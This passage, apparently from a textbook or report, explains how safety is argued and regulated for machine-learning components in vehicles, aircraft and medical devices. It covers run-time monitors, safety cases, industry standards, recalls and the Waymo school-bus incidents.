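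At ten pictures a second, 10,000 pictures take about 17 minutes, so alarms would come every 1.7 seconds on average. A designer could require three alarms in a row before the system reacts. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce their rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 8,000, but consecutive pictures are too similar for their false alarms to be independent. Waiting also delays the response to a real error.

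Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms make people distrust a monitor and can slow the system. They recommend that developers set a maximum false-alarm rate at a required detection rate instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

### What the system can do on an alarm

How many alarms are acceptable depends on the consequences of responding to them. A diagnostic device can refer a doubtful scan to a specialist, which only delays the result, whereas a car that brakes hard may be hit from behind.

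Suppose the shuttle in the example above stops at every alarm. Assume that one in 100 model errors would injure someone and that stopping always prevents the injury. The 95 correct alarms then prevent 0.95 injuries on average. If one stop in 1,000 causes an injury, the 590 stops cause 0.59 injuries on average, so the monitor prevents more injuries than it causes. If one stop in 500 causes an injury, the stops cause 1.18, and the shuttle would be safer without the monitor. The designer could make the shuttle slow down instead of stopping, or stop only for the strongest alarms.

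When an air taxi's person detector cannot be trusted, the aircraft can hover and look again, fly to another landing site or ask a pilot to take over. These responses keep it safe only while they remain available. Torens and colleagues point out, for example, that false detections of people could block many landing sites at once. Even an alarm that is safe for one aircraft could cause trouble if the same fog bank made a whole fleet divert.

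The system also needs a rule for when to use the model again. If a single alarm disabled the model for the rest of the flight, it would rarely be available. Switching back as soon as the alarm clears could make control alternate between the model and its backup. A designer might therefore require ten seconds without an alarm before switching back.

Earlier warnings give people more time to respond. Torens and colleagues suggest several warning levels before a system leaves its operational design domain (ODD). Their design shows the pilot the live picture, a warning light and a count of the pictures rejected in the last 30 seconds. They had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* proposes monitors that learn to predict from a sequence of observations when a system is about to leave its ODD.

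### The regress objection

A monitor that learns from data has errors of its own, so it may need a second monitor, which may need a third. The National Academies committee gives the example of a driving system that may operate only in good weather and uses computer vision to check for fog. When the vision system fails to recognise fog, the car continues to drive outside its operational design domain (ODD).

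Novelty detectors that use a network's internal features can also miss differences that the network never learned to represent. The committee calls deep networks "lazy" because they learn only the features that their training task requires. Suppose all the signs in a training set are red, so the network learns to distinguish them by shape alone. A blue sign shaped like a stop sign then produces the same internal features as a red stop sign, and therefore the same novelty score, so no cutoff can separate the two. A monitor that examined the raw colours would detect the difference, but it might also raise alarms about black ceilings.

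A run-time monitor can be useful without being perfect. Catching 95 of a model's 100 errors is a large gain, provided that the monitor still works on the inputs that cause the model to fail. A monitor that detects 95 percent of ordinary errors might detect a far smaller share of errors on novel objects, which are unfamiliar to both the model and the monitor.

Engineers can also stop the regress with a simple monitor, such as the shuttle's stopping-distance checker or a rule that compares height with 50 metres. But simple rules work only for conditions the system can measure. The ODD for the runway model required clear daylight, which Dario and colleagues could not check because their data contained no weather information.

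Independent sensors help for a similar reason. The drone calculated its height from satellite positioning and a terrain map, so a dirty lens could not affect the height check. The check was not fully independent, because the model and its monitors ran on the same onboard computer. It also could not detect an unfamiliar object on the ground.

To test a novelty detector directly, developers can hold out known novelties. They remove every picture of an electric scooter from the training data, train the model and its monitor, and then check whether scooters raise an alarm. Repeating this with other kinds of object gives an estimate of how often the monitor detects something new. If it detects all of ten held-out kinds, the share it would miss could still be as high as 26 percent, because

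(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

Even that limit assumes that the ten and any future novelties are drawn at random from the same population, but the developers chose objects they already knew about. Hodge and colleagues warn that detectors may do well on the kinds of novelty used in development and poorly on others. Large pretrained models make the test even less reliable. If such a model was trained on pictures from across the internet, those pictures probably included scooters, so removing scooters from the developers' own data does not make them new to the model.

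## The safety case and what regulators accept in cars, aircraft and medical devices

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe. For a vehicle, the evidence might include test results showing that a monitor detects ten held-out kinds of object, and a record of 600 staged encounters without a miss. Neither is enough by itself to show that the vehicle is safe, so developers combine them in the safety case. In some sectors, a regulator must accept the safety case before the product goes into use.

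### The parts of a safety case

A safety case consists of claims about the system, evidence for them, an argument connecting the two, and the assumptions the argument depends on. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

For the driverless shuttle's pedestrian detector, the main claim might be that missed pedestrians lead to at most 20 injuries per million encounters within the ODD. The table outlines its supporting claims.

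| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The ODD lists every condition that affects detection | Expert review and trial runs | No unlisted condition matters |
| The detector misses at most 1% of adults in daylight | 300 staged encounters without a miss | Staged encounters vary as real ones do |
| It misses at most 0.5% of children at dusk | 600 staged encounters without a miss | The same |
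| One daylight miss in 1,000 and one dusk miss in five cause an injury | Braking tests and simulation | Simulated pedestrians move like real ones |
| The shuttle stops before rain exceeds 5 mm per hour | Tests of the rain gauge and the fallback | Rain intensifies by at most 1 mm per hour each minute |

The claims add up to 20 injuries only if one encounter in a hundred involves a child at dusk, the share the designers used to derive the two miss rates. Suppose a school opens on the route and the share of children at dusk rises to 3 percent. The total becomes 970,000 × 1% × 0.001 + 30,000 × 0.5% × 0.2, or about 40 injuries. The main claim is now false, although every test result is still correct.

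Small doubts also add up. A reviewer who is 95 percent sure of each of the five supporting claims, and whose doubts are independent, should be only about 77 percent sure (0.95⁵) that all five are true.

### How a safety case differs from a checklist

An assessor with a checklist asks whether the developer completed each task on it. A developer could satisfy the item "test at dusk" with 20 pictures. In a safety case, the developer must explain why the number and choice of pictures are enough to support the safety claim.

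Checklists are quicker to audit than safety cases and apply the same requirements to every company. They work well for seat belts because engineers have learned what to test from decades of crashes. Nobody has comparable experience with learned components, so a checklist written today would probably omit something important. Developers can use both methods, since compliance with a standard can serve as evidence in a safety case.

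### Confirmation bias

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson objected that engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and discount contrary evidence. She wanted them to look for ways the system could be unsafe instead.

The usual example is the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had led the work on the Nimrod's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the company had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". Many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years.

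Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having people who know the aircraft write them, and calling them "risk cases". Other supporters of safety cases record each reason why a claim might be false, called a defeater, and remove it only when they have evidence against it. A defeater for the dusk claim might be that none of the children in the staged tests wore dark coats.

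Outsiders can also check a written argument. In the published safety case for SMIRK, the simulated braking system, a result was accepted even though it exceeded the case's own written limit, and any reader can find the discrepancy. Checklists and hazard analyses are open to bias too, since the same engineers work on them under the same deadlines.

These are good reasons to keep safety cases, but they don't fully answer Leveson. A defeater helps only if somebody thinks of it, and a reviewer paid by the developer may not look hard. There is also little experimental evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents.

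### Four standards for cars

Car developers draw on four main standards, which deal with different parts of the problem.

| Standard | What it addresses | What it requires for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition 2018) | Faults in electronics and software | A safe response if the camera cable snaps or a program crashes |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Parts that work as built but are not good enough | A search for situations, such as low sun, in which the detector misses people |
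| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | The whole autonomous product | A safety case that covers a long list of topics, with independent assessment |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Learned components in vehicles | Safety requirements for the model and its data, and an argument that it meets them |

ISO 26262 grades each hazard by severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means that people can rarely prevent the harm). Adding the three scores reproduces the standard's table, in which a total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For the shuttle, hitting a pedestrian scores 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and, because there is no driver, 3 for controllability, which makes it ASIL D. If a driver could usually brake in time, controllability would be 2 and the level would fall to C. A lot can depend on that assumption about the driver, as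 the Uber crash showed.

Under ISO 21448, developers reduce the risk from dangerous situations they know about and search for ones they don't. They set their own acceptance criteria and have to justify them. UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum crash rate either. ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to addressing data requirements and accuracy targets, but it is a "publicly available specification", which ISO issues before agreeing on a full standard. US federal law doesn't require developers to follow any of these documents.

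### Waymo's safety case framework

Waymo described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). The main claim of its safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk, a term from the ISO standards. Risk is unreasonable if society would judge it unacceptable in the circumstances, so the claim allows some crashes.

Waymo divides hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the car's equipment, such as a failed sensor. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as when it turns across another vehicle's path. Operational hazards come from running the service, such as when a passenger opens a door in front of a cyclist. For each layer, the company sets acceptance criteria and collects evidence from analysis, simulation, closed tracks and public roads. It then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the software, and compares its predictions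 with what happens in service.

The framework also includes a credibility review, in which Waymo examines the quality of each piece of evidence and whether the whole argument justifies the claim. This is a sensible response to confirmation bias. But Waymo published the framework without the full case and its evidence, so outsiders can assess the method but not how well the company applied it. The fleet's crash record is better public evidence of safety than the framework.

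### Who approves a driverless car in the United States

No federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights but not how well a computer drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate later and order a recall. States add their own rules. California, for example, requires a permit from its motor vehicle department and another from its utilities commission before a company can charge passengers for driverless rides.

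A car without a steering wheel or pedals conflicts with standards that assume a human driver, so its maker needs a federal exemption. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received the first commercial exemption. The government has also proposed changing the standards themselves. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars. Carter's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (2026) describes further equipment proposals.

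None of these equipment changes involves testing whether the car can recognise a pedestrian. In July 2026 the government was working on requirements for driving behaviour, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA plans to start by asking for public comment on how to assess performance, and expects to end up with objective, repeatable tests. The National Academies committee wants a larger change, with manufacturers showing that a system is safe enough before it is widely used. It contrasts this with investigating safety after accidents.

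### The EU and the United Nations

In the EU, a national authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. A 2022 EU regulation requires documents showing that an automated driving system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios. Under this scheme, manufacturers can register up to 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type a year.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift that limit, starting with cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. The manufacturer must specify the smallest person or other vulnerable road user that the car can detect. Testers then place an object of that size in the car's path, for instance behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing and can add scenarios.

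On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must present a safety case with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. They must also have an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles in service.

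The rules come in two versions. One is a UN regulation for countries that recognise each other's approvals. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains that such regulations become part of EU approval law once the EU publishes them. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the other is a technical regulation that each country must put into effect through its own procedures. The US belongs to the agreement behind the second version, so the UN vote did not create a federal approval requirement there.

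The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July 2026 to object to the UN regulation, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. It would be stopped only if more than a fifth of the member governments objected. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), however, UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote.

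The UN rules require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but they set no maximum crash rate. British officials proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply this benchmark, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records two approaches the officials would allow. One compares the system with a reference driver. If that driver reacts in one second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, stopping from 30 km/h takes 15.3 metres, so a shuttle at that speed would have to avoid hitting anyone who appears further away than that. The other specifies good behaviour, such as slowing down beside parked vans. Both approaches set a higher standard than the average driver meets.

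### The United Kingdom

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will require the government to authorise self-driving vehicles, but much of it is not yet in force. TaxiPoint reports that full implementation is planned for the second half of 2027. Ministers consulted until September 2026 on draft safety principles, which also use a careful and competent driver as the benchmark, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

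Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to run driverless taxi and bus services. They also need consent from local authorities or transport bodies, which may consider more than crashes. The criteria in the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) include congestion, accessibility and access for emergency services. London's first robotaxi service did not use the new permits. Its cars hold ordinary private-hire licences, which legally require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

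### Why aviation's software rules do not fit a trained model

An aircraft needs approval before it can carry passengers, and the aviation authority usually gets involved early in the development of its safety systems. For software, engineers follow the DO-178C guideline. They write detailed requirements, trace each piece of code to a requirement and test that the code meets the requirements. The software's development assurance level (DAL) determines how rigorous this work must be. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, through C, for "major" failures, to E, for software with no effect on safety.

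Two of these methods give little information about a neural network. An engineer can trace a line of code that reads "if height is below 300 metres, sound the alarm" to a requirement, but can't trace a parameter with the value 0.37 to a requirement of its own. Engineers also measure which lines of code their tests have run, because an untested line may contain a mistake. But a network's program mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a test with one picture can run nearly every line without showing how the model handles other pictures.

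SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) sets out these problems. It comes from the organisation's joint committee with EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards. Existing methods still apply to the program that runs the network and the computer it runs on, and only the learned behaviour needs new methods.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which extends the checks to the data and the training process. Developers

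1. write requirements for the component, its ODD and its data
2. collect and label the data, and check them against those requirements
3. train the model and record how they did it
4. test the model on new data from the ODD and on disturbed inputs, such as blurred pictures
5. convert the model into software for the aircraft's computer and check that its behaviour has not changed
6. confirm that the data and the training process met their requirements, then test the complete system

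EASA draws these steps as a W because training adds a second descent and ascent to the ordinary V. Its data requirements resemble those in AMLAS but are more closely linked to aircraft certification.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover systems that assist people and systems that act under human oversight. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. A concept paper released in June (EASA, 2026) goes further by covering reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and operations where there may be no person present. The November specifications and the June paper are both non-binding proposals issued for comment.

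EASA requires more evidence when safety depends more on a system's output. It says a software tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently checks all its output. It also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, which fits the evidence on inattentive drivers and on radiologists who follow wrong suggestions.

### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

The SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing a standard for learned components, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee had aimed to publish it in June 2026, but as of early December it is still a draft, with a target date of 31 December according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*. The first American ballot drew about 1,800 comments.

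According to the committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning, and the model must stop learning before it enters service. Developers cannot use the standard for a component that needs a level above DAL C. They could use it for the alert for taxiing pilots, which is a minor function, but not for a network that lands an airliner without any other protection. The committee presents these limits as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology.

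The amount of testing required is a reason to set the limit at about this point. A major failure is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year could complete in one year. Demonstrating the rate allowed for hazardous failures, the next level up, would take the same fleet 100 years. The committee does not give this as its reason, but testing alone could not provide the evidence needed for a higher limit.

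The presentation treats a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and an accepted level of error. These statements are compatible only if "correct" means meeting the stated error rate, not getting every answer right.

Designers can still use a learned component as part of a more critical function. Under aviation's system guideline, ARP4754, a function whose failure would be catastrophic can sometimes combine a level A part with an independent level C part. A conventional monitor and backup controller at level A could therefore protect an aircraft from a learned controller at level C. Designers would have to show that no single error could make both parts fail. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) gives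 perception in poor visibility as one task for which conventional engineering has no ready solution, so the industry has a reason to attempt such designs.

### Medical devices

Medical device manufacturers manage risk under ISO 14971. They start from the intended use, identify hazards, and estimate how likely and severe each harm could be. They then reduce the risks, preferably through design, and judge whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. The standard lets the manufacturer set the acceptable level of risk.

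The probability of harm often has two parts, the chance of a hazardous situation and the chance that it leads to harm. Suppose one chest scan in 100 shows a tumour and a model misses a tenth of them. The hazardous situation then occurs in one scan in 1,000. If the radiologist also misses a fifth of these tumours and each delay harms the patient, the probability of harm is

0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002

or 2 in 10,000. If radiologists trust the model too much and overlook half of the tumours it misses, the figure rises to 5 in 10,000, although the model has not changed.

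In the US, most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, but its technology may differ if the difference raises no new kinds of safety question and the evidence shows that the device is as safe and effective. IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic eye disease, had no predicate, so it needed a separate procedure for novel devices. Its trial had a preset goal of detecting more than 85 percent of patients with the disease. Later devices could then use IDx-DR as their predicate.

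Comparing a new device with a predicate avoids repeated work, but small losses in performance could add up. If each new device in a line detected two percentage points fewer cases than its predecessor, and each passed as equivalent, the sixth would detect ten points fewer than the first. A fixed performance goal would prevent this.

For an AI function, manufacturers usually submit results from tests on data not used in training, preferably from several hospitals, and break them down by patient group. If the device assists a doctor, the FDA may also want a study comparing doctors' performance with and without it. The FDA's draft recommendations of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, cover data, validation, labelling and monitoring. They include an example "model card", a short public summary of what a model does and how well it performs.

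The draft is not binding and is marked "Not for Implementation". The final version is on the FDA's "B-list" of guidance, which the agency intends to publish only as resources permit. By contrast, the FDA has finished its guidance on changes agreed in advance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

### The three sectors compared

| | Cars | Aircraft | Medical devices |
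|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | Developer states it; EU and UN approval examines it | Separate domains for the system and the learned component, with ranges and distributions | Intended use, mainly the condition and the patients |
| Data requirements | ISO/PAS 8800, which is voluntary in the US | Detailed in EASA's proposals and draft ED-324 | Recommendations in the FDA's draft |
| Numerical target | No general crash limit; UN and UK use a competent, careful driver | Failure rate per flight hour, set by severity | No general limit; comparison with a predicate or a goal for the trial |
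| Independent review | None by a US federal agency before sale; approval authority in the EU | Aviation authority, from early in development | FDA before sale for most AI devices |
| Permitted criticality | No general limit; some cars do all the driving | Up to DAL C in the first issue of ED-324 | No fixed limit, but a clinician usually makes the decision |

The clinician's role sets medical imaging apart. The National Academies committee points out that safety-critical systems generally must be safe without human intervention, whereas medical models usually advise a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient. Relying on the practitioner makes approval easier, but this safeguard may be weaker than it appears.

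### Why aviation restricts what cars already use

The most direct reason learned components drive robotaxis but are kept out of critical functions in airliners is legal. An airliner cannot carry passengers until an authority accepts the safety evidence, and there is no agreed method for learned components. American carmakers need no such federal approval, so robotaxis entered service while their standards were still developing. Their earlier entry is therefore little indication that the evidence for them was better.

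Driverless cars also need machine learning more than airliners do. Airliners already navigate and land with instruments, radio signals and conventional software. A driverless car in a city has to recognise pedestrians, and nobody has hand-written adequate software rules for that, so carmakers cannot build one without learned components.

The baseline for judging a learned component also differs between industries. In a car, the system replaces a human driver, and US roads have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 270 per billion hours at 25 miles per hour. Aviation allows one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion hours, which is about 270 times stricter. The comparison is rough, since the road figure includes deaths from every cause and the aviation limit covers a single kind of failure that could kill hundreds of people. But a new driving system can make many errors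 and still be safer than human drivers, while a similar error rate in an airliner could make a very safe system worse.

A car can usually stop within seconds, which gives its designers a fallback that isn't available for an aircraft in flight. The Cruise crash shows, however, that stopping safely is harder than it sounds.

These reasons justify a stricter limit for airliners than for cars, but not putting driverless cars into service without federal review. A car's lower speed and easier fallback only make a safety case easier to write.

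## Updates, field monitoring and recalls

A regulator or company approves one version of a product for the conditions that developers tested, but both the product and the conditions can change. For example, a new school on the driverless shuttle's route can undermine its safety case even if the software stays the same. Developers can retrain the model for the new conditions, but the old test results come from the previous model.

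### How retraining can cause new errors

When ordinary software changes, engineers can often use change impact analysis to trace which functions use the altered code, then retest only those. If the shuttle's programmers correct the function that opens the doors, they have little reason to retest the headlights. A trained model is harder to divide this way because the same parameters help produce every answer.

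A detector with two parameters is enough to show the effect. It gives each object the score

score = w₁ · height + w₂ · edges

and reports a pedestrian if the score is above 1. Height is in units of two metres, and *w₁* stays at 0.6. Developers retrain the detector on pictures of kneeling people, which raises *w₂* from 0.6 to 0.8.

| Object | Height | Edges | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
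| Kneeling person | 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Litter bin | 0.4 | 1 | 0.84 | 1.04 |

The detector now finds the kneeling person, but it also reports the litter bin as a pedestrian. The new pictures contained no bins. In a network with millions of parameters, nobody can list the inputs that an update affects, and those inputs may look nothing like the new training data.

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Sijie Yan and colleagues (2021) use the term "negative flip" for an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose an update reduces the errors on 10,000 verification pictures from 500 to 400. It may have corrected 250 errors and introduced 150 new ones. If most of the new errors involve children at dusk, the shuttle has become more dangerous even though its accuracy has risen from 95 to 96 percent. Testers therefore need to compare the two versions picture by picture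 and report the flips for each scenario.

### From a field report to a new release

Suppose the shuttle begins to brake late for people on electric scooters. The developer would go through these steps:

1. Detect the problem from records of hard braking, monitor alarms or complaints.
2. Characterise it. The detector may be missing the riders, or the planner may expect them to move at walking speed. More scooter pictures would help only if the detector is at fault.
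3. Collect data on scooters at various speeds, in rain and at dusk.
4. Retrain the model.
5. Re-verify it on new scooter data and on every existing scenario.
6. Release it to a few shuttles first, and keep the old version ready in case they have to go back.

Repeated attempts make the fifth step less reliable. Suppose a version that isn't good enough has a 5 percent chance of passing the tests by luck. If the team tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Testing the successful version again on data not used for any earlier version would cut the chance of accepting an inadequate version to about 3 percent.

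A gradual release limits the harm from a bad update but also delays its discovery. In a fleet that drives two million miles a week, a fault that appears once per million miles shows up twice a week on average. If only 5 percent of the cars have the new version, the fault takes ten weeks on average to appear.

Dietterich argues that design is never finished, and that developers should keep the design process "on standby" so they can resume it when a new hazard appears. In practice, this means keeping the staff, data and test equipment after the product is on sale. He counts budget cuts and staff reductions among the disturbances an organisation has to withstand to keep a system safe.

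### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off. A media report of the incident prompted NHTSA to open an investigation in October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

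More reports came from Austin, Texas, where the school district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By late November the district had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

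Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) links the fault to features that keep the company's cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. Because of these features, a car waiting at a school bus could wrongly determine that it was in the way and drive on. The features already existed, but the fault appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do.

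A change to one part of the system had therefore made an unchanged part behave incorrectly. This can happen with or without machine learning. Waymo did not say in its report whether the new prediction method involved retraining, so there is no basis for blaming the training data.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known event that Waymo attributes to the fault |
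| October | Engineers identify the fault |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for 3,067 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo had finished installing the remedy before it filed the notice, and no car had to go to a garage. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the update of the last car. The fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time, based on NHTSA's figure of two million miles a week. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

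### Did the fix work?

The district's lawyer wrote to Waymo on 20 November that five violations had occurred since 5 November. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the fix. But by late January 2026 the district's count had reached 23, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall.

One of the later cases had a different immediate cause, the failure of a human safeguard. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January. The Waymo correctly stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

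NHTSA said in November 2026 that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo said the fix was complete. In its new query, NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

A majority of incidents after the fix means that the problem continued, but the fix may still have had an effect. If the cars passed three buses a week for nine weeks before the fix and one a week for 30 school weeks after it, there would be 27 incidents before and 30 after, even though the weekly rate had fallen by two thirds. A larger fleet would also meet more buses. To calculate a rate per encounter, investigators need the number of times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus, which NHTSA requested from the company in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

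Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo told news outlets it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging if Waymo's account is complete, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, as in the first event in Waymo's own recall report.

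The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny, and nobody has yet established why the later ones happened. Waymo's explanation may not account for all the earlier ones either. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reports six incidents since May 2025. If any of them happened before the August release, that release cannot have caused them all. A recall query is a set of questions and does not establish that the remedy failed, but it can lead to a new or wider recall.

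### Restricting use while a fix is uncertain

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its software fixes were sufficient.

Waymo restricted its service in two recalls in 2026, according to NHTSA. In one, its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, so it tightened their weather limits while it developed a remedy. In the other, they could enter closed construction zones on freeways, so it restricted freeway driving until it had a software fix.

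Both restrictions narrow the operational design domain (ODD), and their effect is much easier to predict than that of new software. For example, a car parked at school times cannot pass a school bus. The Austin request would have cut Waymo's service by about eight hours a day, and some passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass school buses. Still, when violations continued after the fix, a temporary restriction near bus stops would have reduced the risk from Waymo's cars while engineers looked for the cause.

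### Changes agreed in advance for medical devices

A maker of an AI medical device normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This discourages useful updates, so the FDA lets manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in their original submission. The FDA says a plan should have three parts, which the table applies to an imaginary model that looks for tumours in chest scans.

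| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Retrain the model to accept images from two more types of scanner |
| Protocol for developing, validating and releasing them | Test on 500 new scans with tumours; require at least 90% detection overall and no loss of more than two points in any patient group |
| Impact assessment | Retraining could make results worse on the old scanners, so repeat the tests on those too |

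If the FDA authorises the device with this plan, the manufacturer can make the described changes without a new submission for each one. If the retrained model detects only 88 percent of the tumours, it fails the protocol and the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Using the model on children, or to find a different disease, would generally need a new submission because the plan doesn't cover it. So would a significant change to the plan.

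The manufacturer sets the pass mark before seeing the results, which makes it harder to lower the standard for a disappointing update. But a plan can include only changes that someone foresaw. Waymo's engineers could hardly have described the school-bus fix in advance, because they did not know about the fault.

### Aviation's fixed models

The first issue of aviation's draft standard rules out models that keep learning in service. If a thousand aircraft each learned from their own flights, they would soon be running a thousand different models, and one model's clean record would be weak evidence that another was safe.

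A manufacturer can still retrain a fixed model on the ground and seek approval for the new version as a design change. The releases in Waymo's recall report are also separate versions, so the main practical difference is who has to accept a new version and how long that takes. Waymo needed no federal approval for its fix and could start installing it six days after deciding to. An airline might have to fly with a known weakness for much longer, and would need a restriction or another safeguard in the meantime.

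### Recalls and adverse events in medical AI

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had issued 182 recalls, covering 60 of the devices (6.3 percent). About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and recalls were more frequent among devices without reported clinical validation.

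The 6.3 percent is not a rate of dangerous AI errors, because it includes recalls for other faults in devices that have an AI function, such as scanners. Many of the devices were also new, so there had been little time for recalls. A model that performs badly for some patients may also never be recalled if nobody notices.

Reports of adverse events give even less information. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) studied reports to the FDA about devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. They found 943 reports, more than 90 percent of which concerned two products, an instrument that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter. The small number of reports about all the other devices could mean that those devices are safe or that hospitals fail to recognise or report their errors. A doctor who discovers a tumour a year late may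 not know that a model missed it on the earlier scan. The database also does not record how many patients each device was used on, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

### Near misses and leading indicators

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Counts of near misses can serve as a leading indicator, a measure that gives warning before accidents happen. For example, Waymo's school-bus violations caused no reported collisions, so they do not appear in its crash statistics, but the same behaviour could kill a child.

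Near misses are useful mainly because they are common. Suppose the shuttle fleet has four near misses a week and one injury a year, and a faulty release doubles both rates. The expected number of near misses over two weeks would rise from eight to 16. Without a fault, the fleet would have 16 or more in less than 1 percent of two-week periods. Detecting the change from injuries alone would take years. The method fails if the release makes injuries more likely without affecting the near misses that the operator counts.

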